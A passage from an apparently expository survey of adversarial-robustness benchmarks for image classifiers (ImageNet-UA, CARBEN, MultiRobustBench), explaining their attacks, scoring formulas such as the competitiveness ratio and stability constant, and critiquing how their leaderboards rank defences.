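| ConvNeXt-V2-large | ordinary, with pretraining | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

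ConvNeXt-V2-large misclassifies every image under ℓ∞ noise, yet its UA2 is almost twice that of the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness to unforeseen attacks does not require ℓp robustness, and that ordinary progress in computer vision has improved it. But the two networks differ greatly in size and design, and adversarial training still helps when both are held fixed. A ConvNeXt the size of ConvNeXt-base has a UA2 of 9.7 without adversarial training, compared with 22.3 for the ℓ∞-trained ConvNeXt-base.

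The ranking in the table also depends heavily on which attacks are included. DINOv2 leads because it keeps 46.2% under Kaleidoscope, where ViT-base keeps 8.1%. Without Kaleidoscope, ViT-base would lead by 28.3 to 25.1. The revision recommends ℓ2 training as a stronger baseline than ℓ∞ training because of their averages in the table, 13.9 and 10.0. Nearly all of that gap comes from JPEG, where the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 keeps 39.7% and the ℓ∞-trained one keeps 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they average 10.2 and 10.4. When models differ much more on one attack than on the rest, that attack can determine their order in a plain average.

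On the CIFAR-10 version of the test, combining PixMix with ℓ∞ training worked better than using either alone. PixMix, which mixes training photographs with patterned images such as fractals, scored 15.0, ℓ∞ training at 4/255 scored 37.3, and the two together scored 45.1. The revision also reports that training against several ℓp norms at once scored 51.1, compared with 21.4 for the best single-norm model. That comparison seems to overstate the gain, since the revision elsewhere lists an ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 model at 45.8, and ℓ∞ training on a much larger set of generated images reached 51.5.

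Kang and colleagues released code and baseline results with both versions, but they did not maintain a public leaderboard for others to enter. The rule against training on the test attacks therefore depends on each research team's honesty.

### CARBEN: several changes to one image

An attacker who can both rotate a photograph and shift its colours has no reason to choose between them. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, built an attack that combines six kinds of change, and it became the basis of CARBEN. These are the permitted ranges:

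| Change | Range |
|---|---|
| Hue | any turn of the colour wheel |
| Saturation | multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | up to 10° either way |
| Brightness | up to 0.2 added or subtracted, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Contrast | pixel values multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| ℓ∞ noise | up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |

Hsiung and colleagues call the first five attacks "semantic". Each has a single setting for the whole image, such as an angle, whereas ℓ∞ noise has a separate value for every colour channel of every pixel. The attack searches for the worst value of each setting the same way PGD searches for noise.

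The result depends on the order of the changes, partly because of arithmetic. If a pixel has value 0.8, adding 0.2 for brightness and then multiplying by 0.7 for contrast gives 0.70, while multiplying first gives 0.76.

A second reason is that the attack optimises each change for the image it receives. If the noise comes last, the attack can fit it to the recoloured picture, where the model may already be less certain, whereas later changes would alter the picture that earlier noise was designed for. Hsiung and colleagues measured the share of correctly classified images that the attack turned into errors on an ℓ∞-trained ImageNet network. The share was 58.2% for contrast followed by noise and 48.8% for noise followed by contrast. With hue in place of contrast, the figures were 72.3% and 64.6%. For this network, all five semantic changes worked better before the noise than after it.

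### Searching for the worst order

Six changes can be applied in 720 orders, too many to try on every image. The order is also discrete, so it has no gradient. Hsiung and colleagues make the order continuous by letting every change be partly in every position.

They keep a table of weights with one row for each position and one column for each change. Every row and every column sums to 1. With only hue and rotation, for example, the first row might put 0.7 on hue and 0.3 on rotation, and the second row the reverse. The first step then blends 0.7 times the recoloured image with 0.3 times the rotated one. The second step applies both changes to this blend and mixes the results using the second row.

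The blended image is only a tool for the search. Because it varies smoothly with the weights, the attack can calculate how the model's loss would respond to each weight. One round of the search goes as follows:

1. Add to each weight the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, and take the exponential so that every entry is positive.
2. Rescale the rows and columns in turn, 20 times, until they all sum to roughly 1 again.
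3. Convert the table into a real order by assigning each change to one position, favouring the largest weights.
4. Apply the changes in that order, searching for the worst setting of each.

The attack stops when the model makes a mistake or after five rounds. Searching for an effective order, instead of using random ones, raised the attack's success rate by an average of nine points on CIFAR-10 and seven on ImageNet. With all six changes applied, the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network had 10.8% accuracy under random ordering and 3.7% under the order found by the search.

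### How CARBEN ranks models

*CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) presents the leaderboard alongside an interactive site where visitors can move sliders, reorder the changes and watch a model's answer switch. The leaderboard's tables for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet list each model's accuracy under AutoAttack, under the five semantic changes combined, and under all six changes combined. The last figure, called Full Attacks, determines the rank.

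Hsiung and colleagues invite submissions to CARBEN on the project's code page. Researchers run the evaluation notebook themselves and submit the results through a form, and the maintainers add the model after confirming the results. Unlike ImageNet-UA, CARBEN has no rule against training on the test attacks, and the defence that Hsiung and colleagues propose trains on them. Generalized adversarial training (GAT) continues training an ℓ∞-trained network on images from the composite attack.

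The CIFAR-10 accuracies below are percentages from the paper that introduced the attack. All four models are ResNet-50s, and the attack selects the order of its perturbations. The third model was trained with perceptual adversarial training (PAT), the defence that Laidlaw and colleagues built on the LPIPS distance.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Five semantic changes | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
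| ordinary | 95.2 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 87.0 | 49.2 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| PAT | 82.4 | 30.2 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| GAT | 82.1 | 41.9 | 66.6 | 21.8 |

ℓ∞ training made the network worse at handling the semantic changes, with less than half the accuracy of the undefended one. Better ℓ∞ defences did not fix this. A WideResNet-34 trained with adversarial weight perturbation, a refinement of ℓ∞ training, scored 56.2% under AutoAttack but 7.9% under the semantic changes. An ordinary network of the same design scored 29.9%.

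GAT was trained on the test attack and the other models weren't, so its large lead is less impressive than it looks. That training would make it ineligible by ImageNet-UA's standard. GAT's score shows that a network can learn to resist these particular combinations, while losing about seven points under AutoAttack, but it is weak evidence of robustness to attacks outside the list. Even with this training, GAT gets almost four images in five wrong when the attacker uses all six changes.

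Hsiung and colleagues also re-ranked the top ten models in RobustBench's ℓ∞ table for CIFAR-10. They compared the rankings using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. *CARBEN* reports a coefficient of 0.16 between the rankings under AutoAttack and the semantic changes, and 0.38 between AutoAttack and all six. From these results, the team concludes that ranking by ℓp attacks alone is biased and incomplete. However, the paper on the attack reports the 0.16 for a different comparison, between random and chosen orders.

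There is little evidence for that. With ten models, a correlation coefficient has to reach about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so these figures cannot distinguish a weak relationship from none or from a moderate one. The top ten entries also have similar AutoAttack scores, so small differences can change their order. The accuracies in the table above are stronger evidence because the order changes by wide margins there.

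### Are whole-image changes too weak?

Dai and colleagues object that CARBEN's colour shifts and rotations are weaker than StAdv and ReColor. For instance, CARBEN rotates the whole image by one angle, while StAdv can move each pixel separately. They therefore doubt that CARBEN's scores reflect robustness to multiple attacks. One of these critics, Pin-Yu Chen, is also an author of CARBEN.

For ℓ∞-trained networks they are right about the individual changes. The network in the table above keeps 79.5% accuracy under rotation alone and 70.8% under hue alone. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a very similar network, which kept 4.8% accuracy under StAdv and 54.5% under ReColor.

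The results for PAT show that whole-image changes are not always the weaker test. Laidlaw and colleagues report 71% accuracy for one PAT network under ReColor, but Hsiung and colleagues found only 64.3% for the same network under the hue attack. Another version of PAT keeps 65% under StAdv and 63.8% under rotation. An attack's strength depends on the range of its settings as well as their number. The hue attack can turn red into green, whereas ReColor allows only small shifts in each colour.

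The objection also doesn't account for attackers who combine the changes. Individually, the five semantic attacks lower the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy from 87.0% by 16.2 points for hue, 2.2 for saturation, 7.5 for rotation, 10.0 for brightness and 7.1 for contrast. These losses add up to 43.0 points, so at least 44.0% of the test images survive all five attacks applied separately, even if no image falls to more than one. Only 21.3% survive the combined attack, so at least 22.7% of the images withstand each attack alone but not the combination.

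Union accuracy misses these images because it lets the attacker choose the best attack for each image but not combine two. ImageNet-UA and MultiRobustBench also miss such images, since they run their attacks one at a time. For the GAT network, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 4.3%, so training on combinations seems to close much of this gap. Part of the extra damage comes from allowing a bigger change, since the combined attack can use the full range of every component at once. Whether that is fair depends on whether people can still recognise the resulting image.

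Attackers can also combine per-pixel changes. Laidlaw and Feizi combined ReColor, StAdv and ordinary pixel noise into one attack and trained a small CIFAR-10 network against it. The network's accuracy under that attack was still only 3.6%. CARBEN is milder because ℓ∞ noise is its only per-pixel component.

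## MultiRobustBench: attacks, rules and scores

MultiRobustBench also runs its attacks one at a time, but it uses many more than ImageNet-UA. Dai and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023 and call it the first leaderboard for robustness to multiple attacks. CARBEN already had a public table, though it measures combined changes at a single setting. MultiRobustBench covers only CIFAR-10 because its tests take too much computation for large networks and datasets like ImageNet.

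### Nine attack types at 20 strengths

The ranking uses nine attack types, each at 20 evenly spaced strengths. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Attack type | What ε limits | Largest ε | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | total change to the pixel values | 30 | 1.5 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length of the change | 2.5 | 0.125 |
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any one value | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Elastic | displacements, before smoothing | 1 | 0.05 |
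| ℓ1-JPEG | total change to the JPEG wave strengths | 20 | 1 |
| ℓ∞-JPEG | largest change to any one wave strength | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| ReColor | change to each colour | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| StAdv | displacement of each pixel | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| LPIPS | learned perceptual distance | 0.5 | 0.025 |

That makes 180 attacks. Adding the unmodified images gives 181 test conditions, and each counts equally in the average score.

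The strongest ℓ∞ setting, 0.1 (25.5/255), is more than three times the usual 8/255, and the strongest ℓ2 setting, 2.5, is five times the usual 0.5. The human test by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that even an 8/255 change sometimes alters the correct answer, so no model could get close to 100% at the strongest settings. Kang and colleagues match their attack strengths for difficulty, whereas Dai and colleagues space theirs evenly and correct for difficulty in the score.

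The choice of attack types favours some defences over others. Five of the nine types limit a norm, either of the pixel changes or of the JPEG waves, and these noise attacks make up 100 of the 181 conditions. Only Elastic and StAdv move pixels, and they make up 40 conditions. A defence that handles noise well and displacement badly therefore does better in this average than it would if the two kinds had equal weight.

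### How the attacks run

The three ℓp types alone require 60 tests per model. To save time, Dai and colleagues use only two of AutoAttack's four attacks: FAB and the version of APGD that aims at one wrong class at a time. They drop Square Attack and APGD with cross-entropy.

Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 models suggest how much dropping the other attacks weakens the test. For Unlabeled Data, Sensible Adversarial Learning and Neural Level Sets, the two remaining attacks give a robust accuracy within 1.2 points of the full set's. For k-Winners-Take-All, they would give 32.3% instead of 18.5%. The shortened test is about as good as the full one for ordinary networks, but it can overestimate the robustness of a defence that masks its gradients.

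The LPIPS type also combines two attacks by Laidlaw and colleagues, and an image counts as broken if either succeeds. Perceptual PGD takes a step that raises the loss and then moves the image back within the permitted LPIPS distance. The Lagrangian perceptual attack replaces the hard limit with a penalty on distance and optimises the loss and the penalty together. Both attacks measure distance with AlexNet, an early image classifier, regardless of which model is being tested.

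MultiRobustBench weights the penalty on uneven changes by 0.0025/ε for StAdv and 0.0036/ε for ReColor. For StAdv, the weight falls from 0.5 at the weakest setting to 0.025 at the strongest, so a higher ε allows displacements that are larger and less smooth.

Running every attack at all 20 strengths would be slow, so Dai and colleagues use a binary search to find the weakest strength that breaks each image. Suppose the weakest ℓ2 attack that breaks an image has ε = 0.875, the seventh strength. The search could start at the tenth strength, where the attack succeeds, then drop to the fifth, where it fails. It would then try the seventh (success) and the sixth (failure). After these four runs, the image counts as correct up to ε = 0.75 and broken from 0.875 upwards. No image needs more than five runs. Combining these results over the test set gives the model's accuracy at every strength.

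The search assumes that an image broken at one strength is also broken at every higher one. This is true in principle, because a larger limit permits everything a smaller one does, but a real attack sometimes misses an adversarial example that exists. If the attack missed at the tenth strength in this example, the search would move upwards and count the image as correct at the first ten strengths, including four at which the attack could have broken it.

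### Attacks on display that do not affect the rank

The site also shows results for nine attacks that it leaves out of the ranking. Two distort the whole image's geometry. An affine warp shifts, rotates, scales or shears it, and a perspective warp can also tilt it. Four more change the hue, saturation, brightness or contrast, each with a single setting per image. Dai and colleagues exclude these six as too weak, the same objection they raise against CARBEN. The last three are snow, fog and Gabor noise, which Kang and colleagues designed. Dai and colleagues rank only three of that group's attacks, Elastic and the two JPEG attacks, which they describe as the ones aimed at CIFAR-10.

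Leaving out an attack because it is weak is odd when the score already corrects for difficulty. Hsiung and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained network had 70.8% accuracy under their hue attack. If a network trained against that attack kept 90%, the ℓ∞-trained network would have only 79% of that reference accuracy, a considerable shortfall for an attack considered weak.

### Adding a defence or an attack

Entries must meet the same three conditions as on RobustBench: useful gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop. These conditions matter even more here because MultiRobustBench leaves out Square Attack, so all its ranked attacks rely on gradients. The 16 models in the original table meet the conditions easily, since each is an ordinary network defended only by how it was trained.

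MultiRobustBench invites outsiders to contribute attacks as well as defences. While a new defence changes one row of the table, a new attack type would change every score, because the maintainers would have to test all existing entries on it and work out what accuracy a model trained against it can reach.

The table has grown since 2023. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) quote four rows from the official leaderboard, including one for a training method called E-AT that was not among the original 16. They also quote a newer column that gives the computation each defence used in petaFLOPs (10¹⁵ arithmetic operations). The four values range from 6.0 to 621.0. Two of the defences have almost the same average score, but one used about 12 times as much computation as the other (457.0 versus 39.0). Wang and colleagues calculated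 the scores for their own method, so a MultiRobustBench score in a paper may not be an entry in the official table.

Visitors to the site can recalculate the scores using only the attack types they choose, without changing the official ranks. This is useful for assessing a defence that aims to stop only some types. The site also plots up to five defences side by side, with accuracy at every attack strength and a separate score for each attack type. These plots can show a complete failure on one type that can't be seen in the average.

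### The share of attacks seen in training

Unlike ImageNet-UA, MultiRobustBench lets defenders train on the test attacks, and it reports the overlap in a column called "% attacks seen". A test condition counts as seen if the defender trained on the same attack type at equal or greater strength. Unmodified images always count as seen.

Several entries trained on three norms at once, with limits of 2000/255 (about 7.84) for ℓ1, 128/255 (about 0.502) for ℓ2 and 8/255 (about 0.031) for ℓ∞. Of the 20 test strengths for each norm:

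- five ℓ1 strengths are within the limit (1.5, 3, 4.5, 6 and 7.5);
- four ℓ2 strengths are (0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5);
- six ℓ∞ strengths are (0.005 to 0.03 in steps of 0.005).

These and the unmodified images make up 16 of the 181 conditions, or 8.84%, which matches the table. The same count also reproduces the column's other published values.

| Training | Conditions seen | % attacks seen |
|---|---|---|
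| no adversarial examples | 1 | 0.55 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 5 | 2.76 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 16 | 8.84 |
| LPIPS, 1 | 21 | 11.60 |

LPIPS training has the highest share because its limit of 1 is twice the largest LPIPS strength in the test, so all 20 strengths count as seen.

The test is more familiar than these low percentages suggest. For a model trained on the three norms, the column treats all 165 unseen conditions alike, but 45 of them are the same three types of noise at higher strengths. For example, an ℓ∞ change of 0.035 counts as unseen even though the model trained on changes of up to 0.031. Another 40 conditions are JPEG attacks, which also limit an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. Only the remaining 80 use Elastic, ReColor, StAdv or LPIPS.

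### The competitiveness ratio

Dai and colleagues base their main score, the competitiveness ratio (CR), on a game. The rules fix the set K of possible test attacks, the defender's knowledge set and a threshold. CR measures how close the trained model comes to the best achievable performance against K, and the defender wins if it is close enough to meet the threshold.

The score needs an estimate of the best achievable accuracy against each attack P, written acc\*(P). Nobody knows the true value, so Dai and colleagues train three ResNet-18 networks against each attack and average their accuracies. They chose ResNet-18, a fairly small network, because it trains quickly. In total they train 543 networks, three for each of the 180 attacks and three on unmodified images.

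If acc(h, P) is the accuracy of model h under attack P, the two scores that determine the ranks are

CRind-avg(h) = 100 × average over P in K of [ acc(h, P) / acc\*(P) ]

CRind-worst(h) = 100 × minimum over P in K of [ acc(h, P) / acc\*(P) ]

The "ind" is short for "individual", since each accuracy is divided by the reference accuracy for that attack. The site has a separate table for each score.

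Dai and colleagues also define two variants that combine the accuracies before dividing. CRexp divides the model's mean accuracy by the mean reference accuracy. CRmax divides the model's lowest accuracy by the lowest reference accuracy, even if the two come from different attacks. With a single attack type, CRexp is the same as the UAR score from ImageNet-UA.

### Two models under seven scores

An invented example shows how much the choice of score matters. It has two attack types, pixel noise and pixel displacement, each at two strengths. Model A is very good against noise and poor against displacement, while model B is moderately good against both. The figures are accuracies in percent.

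| Attack | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak noise | 80 | 76 | 64 |
| strong noise | 50 | 45 | 30 |
| weak displacement | 60 | 30 | 36 |
| strong displacement | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Dividing each accuracy by its reference gives ratios of 95, 90, 50 and 20 for model A, and 80, 60, 60 and 80 for model B. We can't calculate union accuracy from the table, because it depends on which images each attack causes a model to misclassify. This example assumes it is 2% for model A and 6% for model B.

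| Score | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain average accuracy | 38.3 | 34.5 | A |
| CRexp | 76.5 | 69.0 | A |
| mUAR | 69.4 | 67.6 | A |
| CRind-avg | 63.8 | 70.0 | B |
| CRind-worst | 20.0 | 60.0 | B |
| CRmax | 20.0 | 80.0 | B |
| union accuracy | 2.0 | 6.0 | B |

The plain average and CRexp rank models in the same order when every attack has equal weight, since CRexp only divides each average by the same constant. Model A leads on both because its advantage against noise is large in absolute terms, 12 points at the weak strength and 15 at the strong one.

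mUAR adds up the accuracies within each attack type before dividing by the reference total. Model A gets 121/130 for noise and 32/70 for displacement, which average 69.4%. Strong displacement contributes only 10 of the 70 reference points for its type, so model B gains little from being four times as accurate there. CRind-avg divides at each strength first, so strong displacement counts as much as any other condition. One extra point of accuracy raises CRind-avg by 2.5 under strong displacement and by 0.3 under weak noise.

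Dai and colleagues argue that mUAR can still be biased by the difficulty of each attack type, whereas their score, CRind-avg, corrects for this. That seems to overstate the difference, because mUAR also divides the results for each type by that type's own reference. CRind-avg adds a correction for each attack strength. This also makes it noisier, because the same small error changes the ratio eight times as much when the reference accuracy is 10% as when it is 80%.

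Their objection to union accuracy, that one very hard attack can pull down every model's score, is stronger. In the example, a model that matched the reference on all four attacks would still have a union accuracy of at most 10%. With limits as high as MultiRobustBench's, every entry's score would probably be pulled down in this way.

Changing the formula made less difference on the real leaderboard than in this example. Dai and colleagues found that the top three models in the average table kept their order under CRexp. The top three in the worst-case table stayed the top three under CRmax, but in reverse order.

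### Why a ratio can exceed 100

The reference accuracy comes from a small network with ordinary training data, so a larger network or one with more data can exceed it. For example, if the reference networks reached 50% near the usual ℓ∞ limit, the RobustBench record of 73.71% would give a ratio of about 147. Dai and colleagues accept this so that better network designs can earn higher scores.

High ratios can cancel out low ones in CRind-avg. A model with a ratio of 150 on half the conditions and 50 on the other half has a CRind-avg of 100, the same as one that matches the reference everywhere. An average of 100 therefore doesn't mean a model is nearly as good as possible against every attack.

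For a small network, though, 100 may be out of reach. The reference values come from a separate specialist model for each attack, and a single model would have to match all of them. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types mutually exclusive if no model can achieve a non-trivial average result against both. Less extreme conflicts seem to be common. Wang and colleagues further trained an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network on one attack type after another, for three passes through the data each. The changes in robust accuracy over all the attacks added up to a small net loss. Some effects also depended on the direction. For example, ℓ∞ training helped against ℓ2 noise, but ℓ2 training made the network worse against ℓ∞ noise.

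Dai and colleagues save each reference network at the point in training where its robust accuracy on the test images is highest. This biases acc\* slightly upward and so slightly lowers every entry's CR.

### Why the worst-case score is not the worst case

CRind-worst uses the one attack for which the model falls furthest short of the reference and applies it to every test image. A real attacker could instead use noise on one image and displacement on the next. An attacker who picks the most damaging perturbation for each input succeeds at least as often as any single attack. Tramèr and Boneh consider this attacker the more natural measure for security, while the average over attack types shows the trade-offs between them most clearly.

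A model's CRind-worst can be 100 even if its accuracy is 0% when the attacker chooses the best attack for each image. If three attacks each break a different third of the images, the model's accuracy is about 67% under each of them, and if the reference accuracies are also 67%, its CRind-worst is 100. An attacker who chose the right attack for each image would break every one. Attacks on real networks usually overlap much more, but the effect is still visible, as in the drop from 4.8% to 1.0% for the ℓ∞-trained network of Laidlaw and colleagues.

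Dividing by the reference also means that a model's lowest ratio may not be for the attack that gives its lowest accuracy. Model B in the example gets only 8% right under strong displacement, its lowest accuracy by far, but its lowest ratios are for strong noise and weak displacement. Readers cannot tell from its CRind-worst of 60 that an attacker using strong displacement would succeed on 92% of the images. The ratios are suitable for judging how good a defence is compared with what is possible, but someone deciding whether a model is safe to use also needs the raw accuracies.

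Even so, CRind-worst is demanding in that an entry can score lower than a program that gives every picture the same label. Such a program would be right on 10% of CIFAR-10 under any attack, because no attack can change its answer, and its CRind-worst would be at least 10, because no reference accuracy exceeds 100%. An entry that scores below 10 does worse than this program under at least one attack.

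### The stability constant

The competitiveness ratio shows how high a model's accuracy is, while the stability constant (SC) shows how sharply that accuracy drops when the attack changes. SC compares attacks the defender trained on with others that are about equally hard, and finds the pair with the steepest change in accuracy.

Dai and colleagues define the difficulty of an attack as the error rate of the ResNet-18 networks trained against it, 100% − acc\*(P). The calculation pairs every attack P that the defender has seen with every other attack P′ whose difficulty is within α = 3 percentage points. For each pair it divides one difference by the other, and SC is the largest result:

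SC = maximum over pairs of [ difference in the model's accuracy between P and P′ ] / [ difference in difficulty between P and P′ ]

An SC of 1 means that the model never loses more accuracy between two attacks than their difference in difficulty. Suppose a model trained on an ℓ2 attack gets 67.00% right under that attack and 34.96% under a StAdv attack. If the attacks' difficulties are 32.00% and 32.07%, the model loses 32.04 points of accuracy over a 0.07-point difference in difficulty, and this pair gives an SC of about 458.

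### A score that may depend on near-ties

The figures in that example are invented, but chosen to match a published score. The original leaderboard had four ℓ2-trained models, with SCs of 457.71, 904.71, 940.29 and 1110.00, all multiples of 1/7 to two decimal places. Only seven of the 100 possible two-digit decimal endings fit a multiple of 1/7, so four unrelated numbers would all fit by chance about once in 40,000 tries.

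All four scores probably come from dividing by the same very small difference in difficulty. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a model's accuracy is always a multiple of 0.01 points. If the difference in difficulty is 0.07 points, each score is a multiple of 1/7, and the four scores correspond to accuracy differences of 32.04, 63.33, 65.82 and 77.70 points. A difference in difficulty of 0.0233 points fits equally well, with accuracy differences a third as large. That value is possible because difficulty is an average over three networks, so it comes in steps of a third of 0.01 points.

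The other groups of models show the same pattern with different divisors.

| Training | Published SCs | Difference in difficulty that fits | Implied differences in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 457.71 to 1110.00 | 0.07 (or 0.0233) | 32.04 to 77.70 (or 10.68 to 25.90) |
| ℓ∞ | 1801.00 to 2309.50 | 0.02 | 36.02 to 46.19 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 1494.00 to 2502.00 | 0.0133 | 19.92 to 33.36 |

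This is an inference from the published scores, and it doesn't identify the attacks in each pair. Two other facts support it. A model's accuracy can't change by more than 100 points, so any pair of attacks that gives an SC of 2502 must differ in difficulty by less than 0.04 points. Dai and colleagues also report that lowering α from 3% to 1% left the SC of every adversarially trained model unchanged, as expected if the attacks in the pairs that determine the scores are almost equally difficult.

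If the inference is right, the size of an SC depends heavily on chance. A difference of 0.07 percentage points is 21 of the 30,000 answers given by the three reference networks, and retraining them from different random starting values could easily double the difference or remove it. Doubling it would halve the result for that pair, though another pair might then set the maximum. Because dividing by a tiny number gives a large result, a pair of attacks that happen to be nearly tied in difficulty can outweigh a pair with a larger difference in difficulty and a much bigger loss of accuracy.

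### Which models SC can compare

The site advises using SC only to compare defences with the same training threat model. The score uses only pairs that include an attack the defender trained on, so models trained on different attacks are measured on different pairs. Their divisors can also be very different. A 20-point loss of accuracy gives an SC of 286 when the difference in difficulty is 0.07 points and 1,000 when it is 0.02.

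Manifold regularization, the only original entry trained without adversarial examples, has an SC of 1.75, while every other entry's is above 450. It trains the network to respond similarly to randomly perturbed copies of an image. The only condition it has seen is the unmodified images, and very few attacks are within three points of these in difficulty. When Dai and colleagues lowered α to 1%, its SC fell to zero because almost no pairs were left to compare. They kept α at 3% so that such defences would still get a score, but an SC this low shows only that the model was stable on the few pairs that qualified.

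Comparing models within one group is more informative. If the same pair of attacks determines the scores of all four ℓ2-trained models, the unreliable divisor is the same for all of them and does not affect their order. In that case, the model with an SC of 457.71 lost 41% as much accuracy between those two attacks as the model with 1110.00. This comparison is fair, but it covers only one pair of attacks out of the thousands in the grid.

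## MultiRobustBench: what the rankings showed

Dai and colleagues opened the leaderboard with 16 CIFAR-10 models from earlier papers. They tested each model on nine attack types, including some it had not been trained on.

| Trained against | Defences |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | PGD training, TRADES, variation regularization, training with synthetic images |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | the same four methods |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | AVG, MAX, MSD, MNG-AC, MNG-AC with extra photographs |
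| LPIPS, 1 | PAT, PAT with variation regularization |
| no adversarial examples | manifold regularization |

PGD training is the standard adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES uses a loss with two terms, one for mistakes on the clean image and one for differences between the model's predictions on the clean and attacked images. AVG and MAX attack every training image in all three norms and train on the average and the largest of the three losses, respectively. MSD builds a single attack by comparing a move in each norm at every step and taking the one that raises the loss most.

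### The average table

The models in first and third place both use MNG-AC, from *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* by Madaan, Shin and Hwang. MNG-AC attacks each training image in one of the three norms, chosen at random. A second network learns what noise to add to the image, and a penalty pushes the classifier to give similar predictions for the clean, attacked and noisy copies. The first-place model also used robust self-training, in which another model guesses labels for extra photographs and the classifier trains on them alongside the original images.

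The runner-up comes from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* by Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues. It was trained with TRADES against ℓ2 changes alone, using a million synthetic images. All three models are WideResNet-28-10s.

| Rank | Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | % attacks seen | CRind-avg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MNG-AC with extra photographs | 88.87 | 8.84 | 67.76 |
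| 2 | ℓ2 training with synthetic images | 91.79 | 2.76 | 65.44 |
| 3 | MNG-AC | 81.45 | 8.84 | 63.54 |

The 16 entries differ in network, data and training attack, so most gaps between their scores can't be attributed to any one of these. The two MNG-AC models are easier to compare because they differ in their data, and the one trained with extra photographs scores 4.2 points higher.

The other pair is the two models by Rebuffi and colleagues, with the ℓ2 version in second place and the ℓ∞ version in seventh. PAT, in sixth place, scored 58.49, so the ℓ∞ version is at least 6.9 points behind the ℓ2 version. Rebuffi and colleagues' approach was the leading one on RobustBench when Dai and colleagues wrote, and RobustBench's ℓ∞ table has by far the most entries. Kang and colleagues had found a similar advantage for ℓ2 training on ImageNet-100.

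Training on more norms did not guarantee a better average. AVG, MAX and MSD, which train on several norms, all rank below seventh, although they use the same large network as the top three. Manifold regularization ranks above them with an 18-layer network and without extra data or adversarial examples.

### The worst-case table

The order changes completely when the score depends on each model's weakest result. The leading entry is then PAT with variation regularization, which penalises the classifier for giving different class scores to two perturbed versions of the same image. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), which shares three authors with the benchmark, introduced this penalty.

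| Rank | Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | CRind-worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PAT with variation regularization | 72.47 | 3.30 |
| 2 | PAT | 71.58 | 3.04 |
| 3 | manifold regularization | 72.14 | 2.47 |

The top-ranked entry scores 3.30, which means that under at least one attack it classifies at most 3.3% of the images correctly. Dai and colleagues conclude that every entry does worse than random guessing.

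The top two models are also nearly tied. If the same attack determines both their scores, the gap between them is at most 26 of the 10,000 test images.

These three models rank fourth to sixth in the average table and have the lowest clean accuracies of all 16. Dai and colleagues suggest that a model may have to give up clean accuracy to improve its worst-case score. The leaderboard is weak evidence for this, because two of the three models were trained in nearly the same way and every worst-case score is close to zero.

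Variation regularization more clearly achieved its purpose, which is to limit the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. It lowered the stability constant from 2309.50 to 1801.00 for ℓ∞ training, from 1110.00 to 904.71 for ℓ2 training, and from 5823.00 to 4947.00 for PAT. But the ℓ2 model trained with synthetic images has an even lower constant, 457.71, without this regularization. That model also has a larger network, so the synthetic images may not explain the whole difference.

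### Displaced pixels do the most damage

Dai and colleagues also calculated an average score for each attack type. Elastic and StAdv, the two types that move pixels, were generally the hardest to resist. The best scores were 38.48 on Elastic and 50.35 on StAdv.

None of the top three models by average score ranks first on Elastic or StAdv. The ℓ∞ model with synthetic images, seventh overall, is best on Elastic, and PAT is best on StAdv. These two attack types make up only 40 of the 181 test conditions, but raising an Elastic score from 38.48 to 100 would add 6.8 points to a model's overall average, about three times the gap between first and second place.

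### Larger networks scored lower

Dai and colleagues trained their own models to separate the effects of network size, training time and data. They used three training attacks (LPIPS up to 0.5, ℓ∞ up to 8/255 and ℓ2 up to 0.5) and trained three copies of each network. They also ran versions of the experiments with all three norms together.

MultiRobustBench tested the effect of model size by comparing ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers. With LPIPS training, the two smaller networks generally had higher clean accuracy and higher competitiveness ratios. With ℓ∞ training, the 101-layer network had much higher clean accuracy, but the smaller ones still had better ratios. The smaller networks also did better with ℓ2 training. With all three norms, the 34-layer network had the best average result and the 18-layer network had the best worst-case result.

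This contradicts the pattern on RobustBench, where larger networks usually do better. Dai and colleagues suspect that large networks fit the training attack too closely and generalise less well to others. But the larger LPIPS-trained networks tended to do better than the smaller ones in the worst case on StAdv and ReColor, two attacks they had not trained on.

The experiment is also too narrow to show that smaller networks are better in general. All four networks trained only on CIFAR-10's ordinary training images, whereas the biggest networks on RobustBench also used up to 300 million synthetic images. A large network may need that much data before its size helps. The experiment also varies the number of layers but leaves out the much wider networks that have the best RobustBench scores.

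### Longer training helped the average and hurt the worst case

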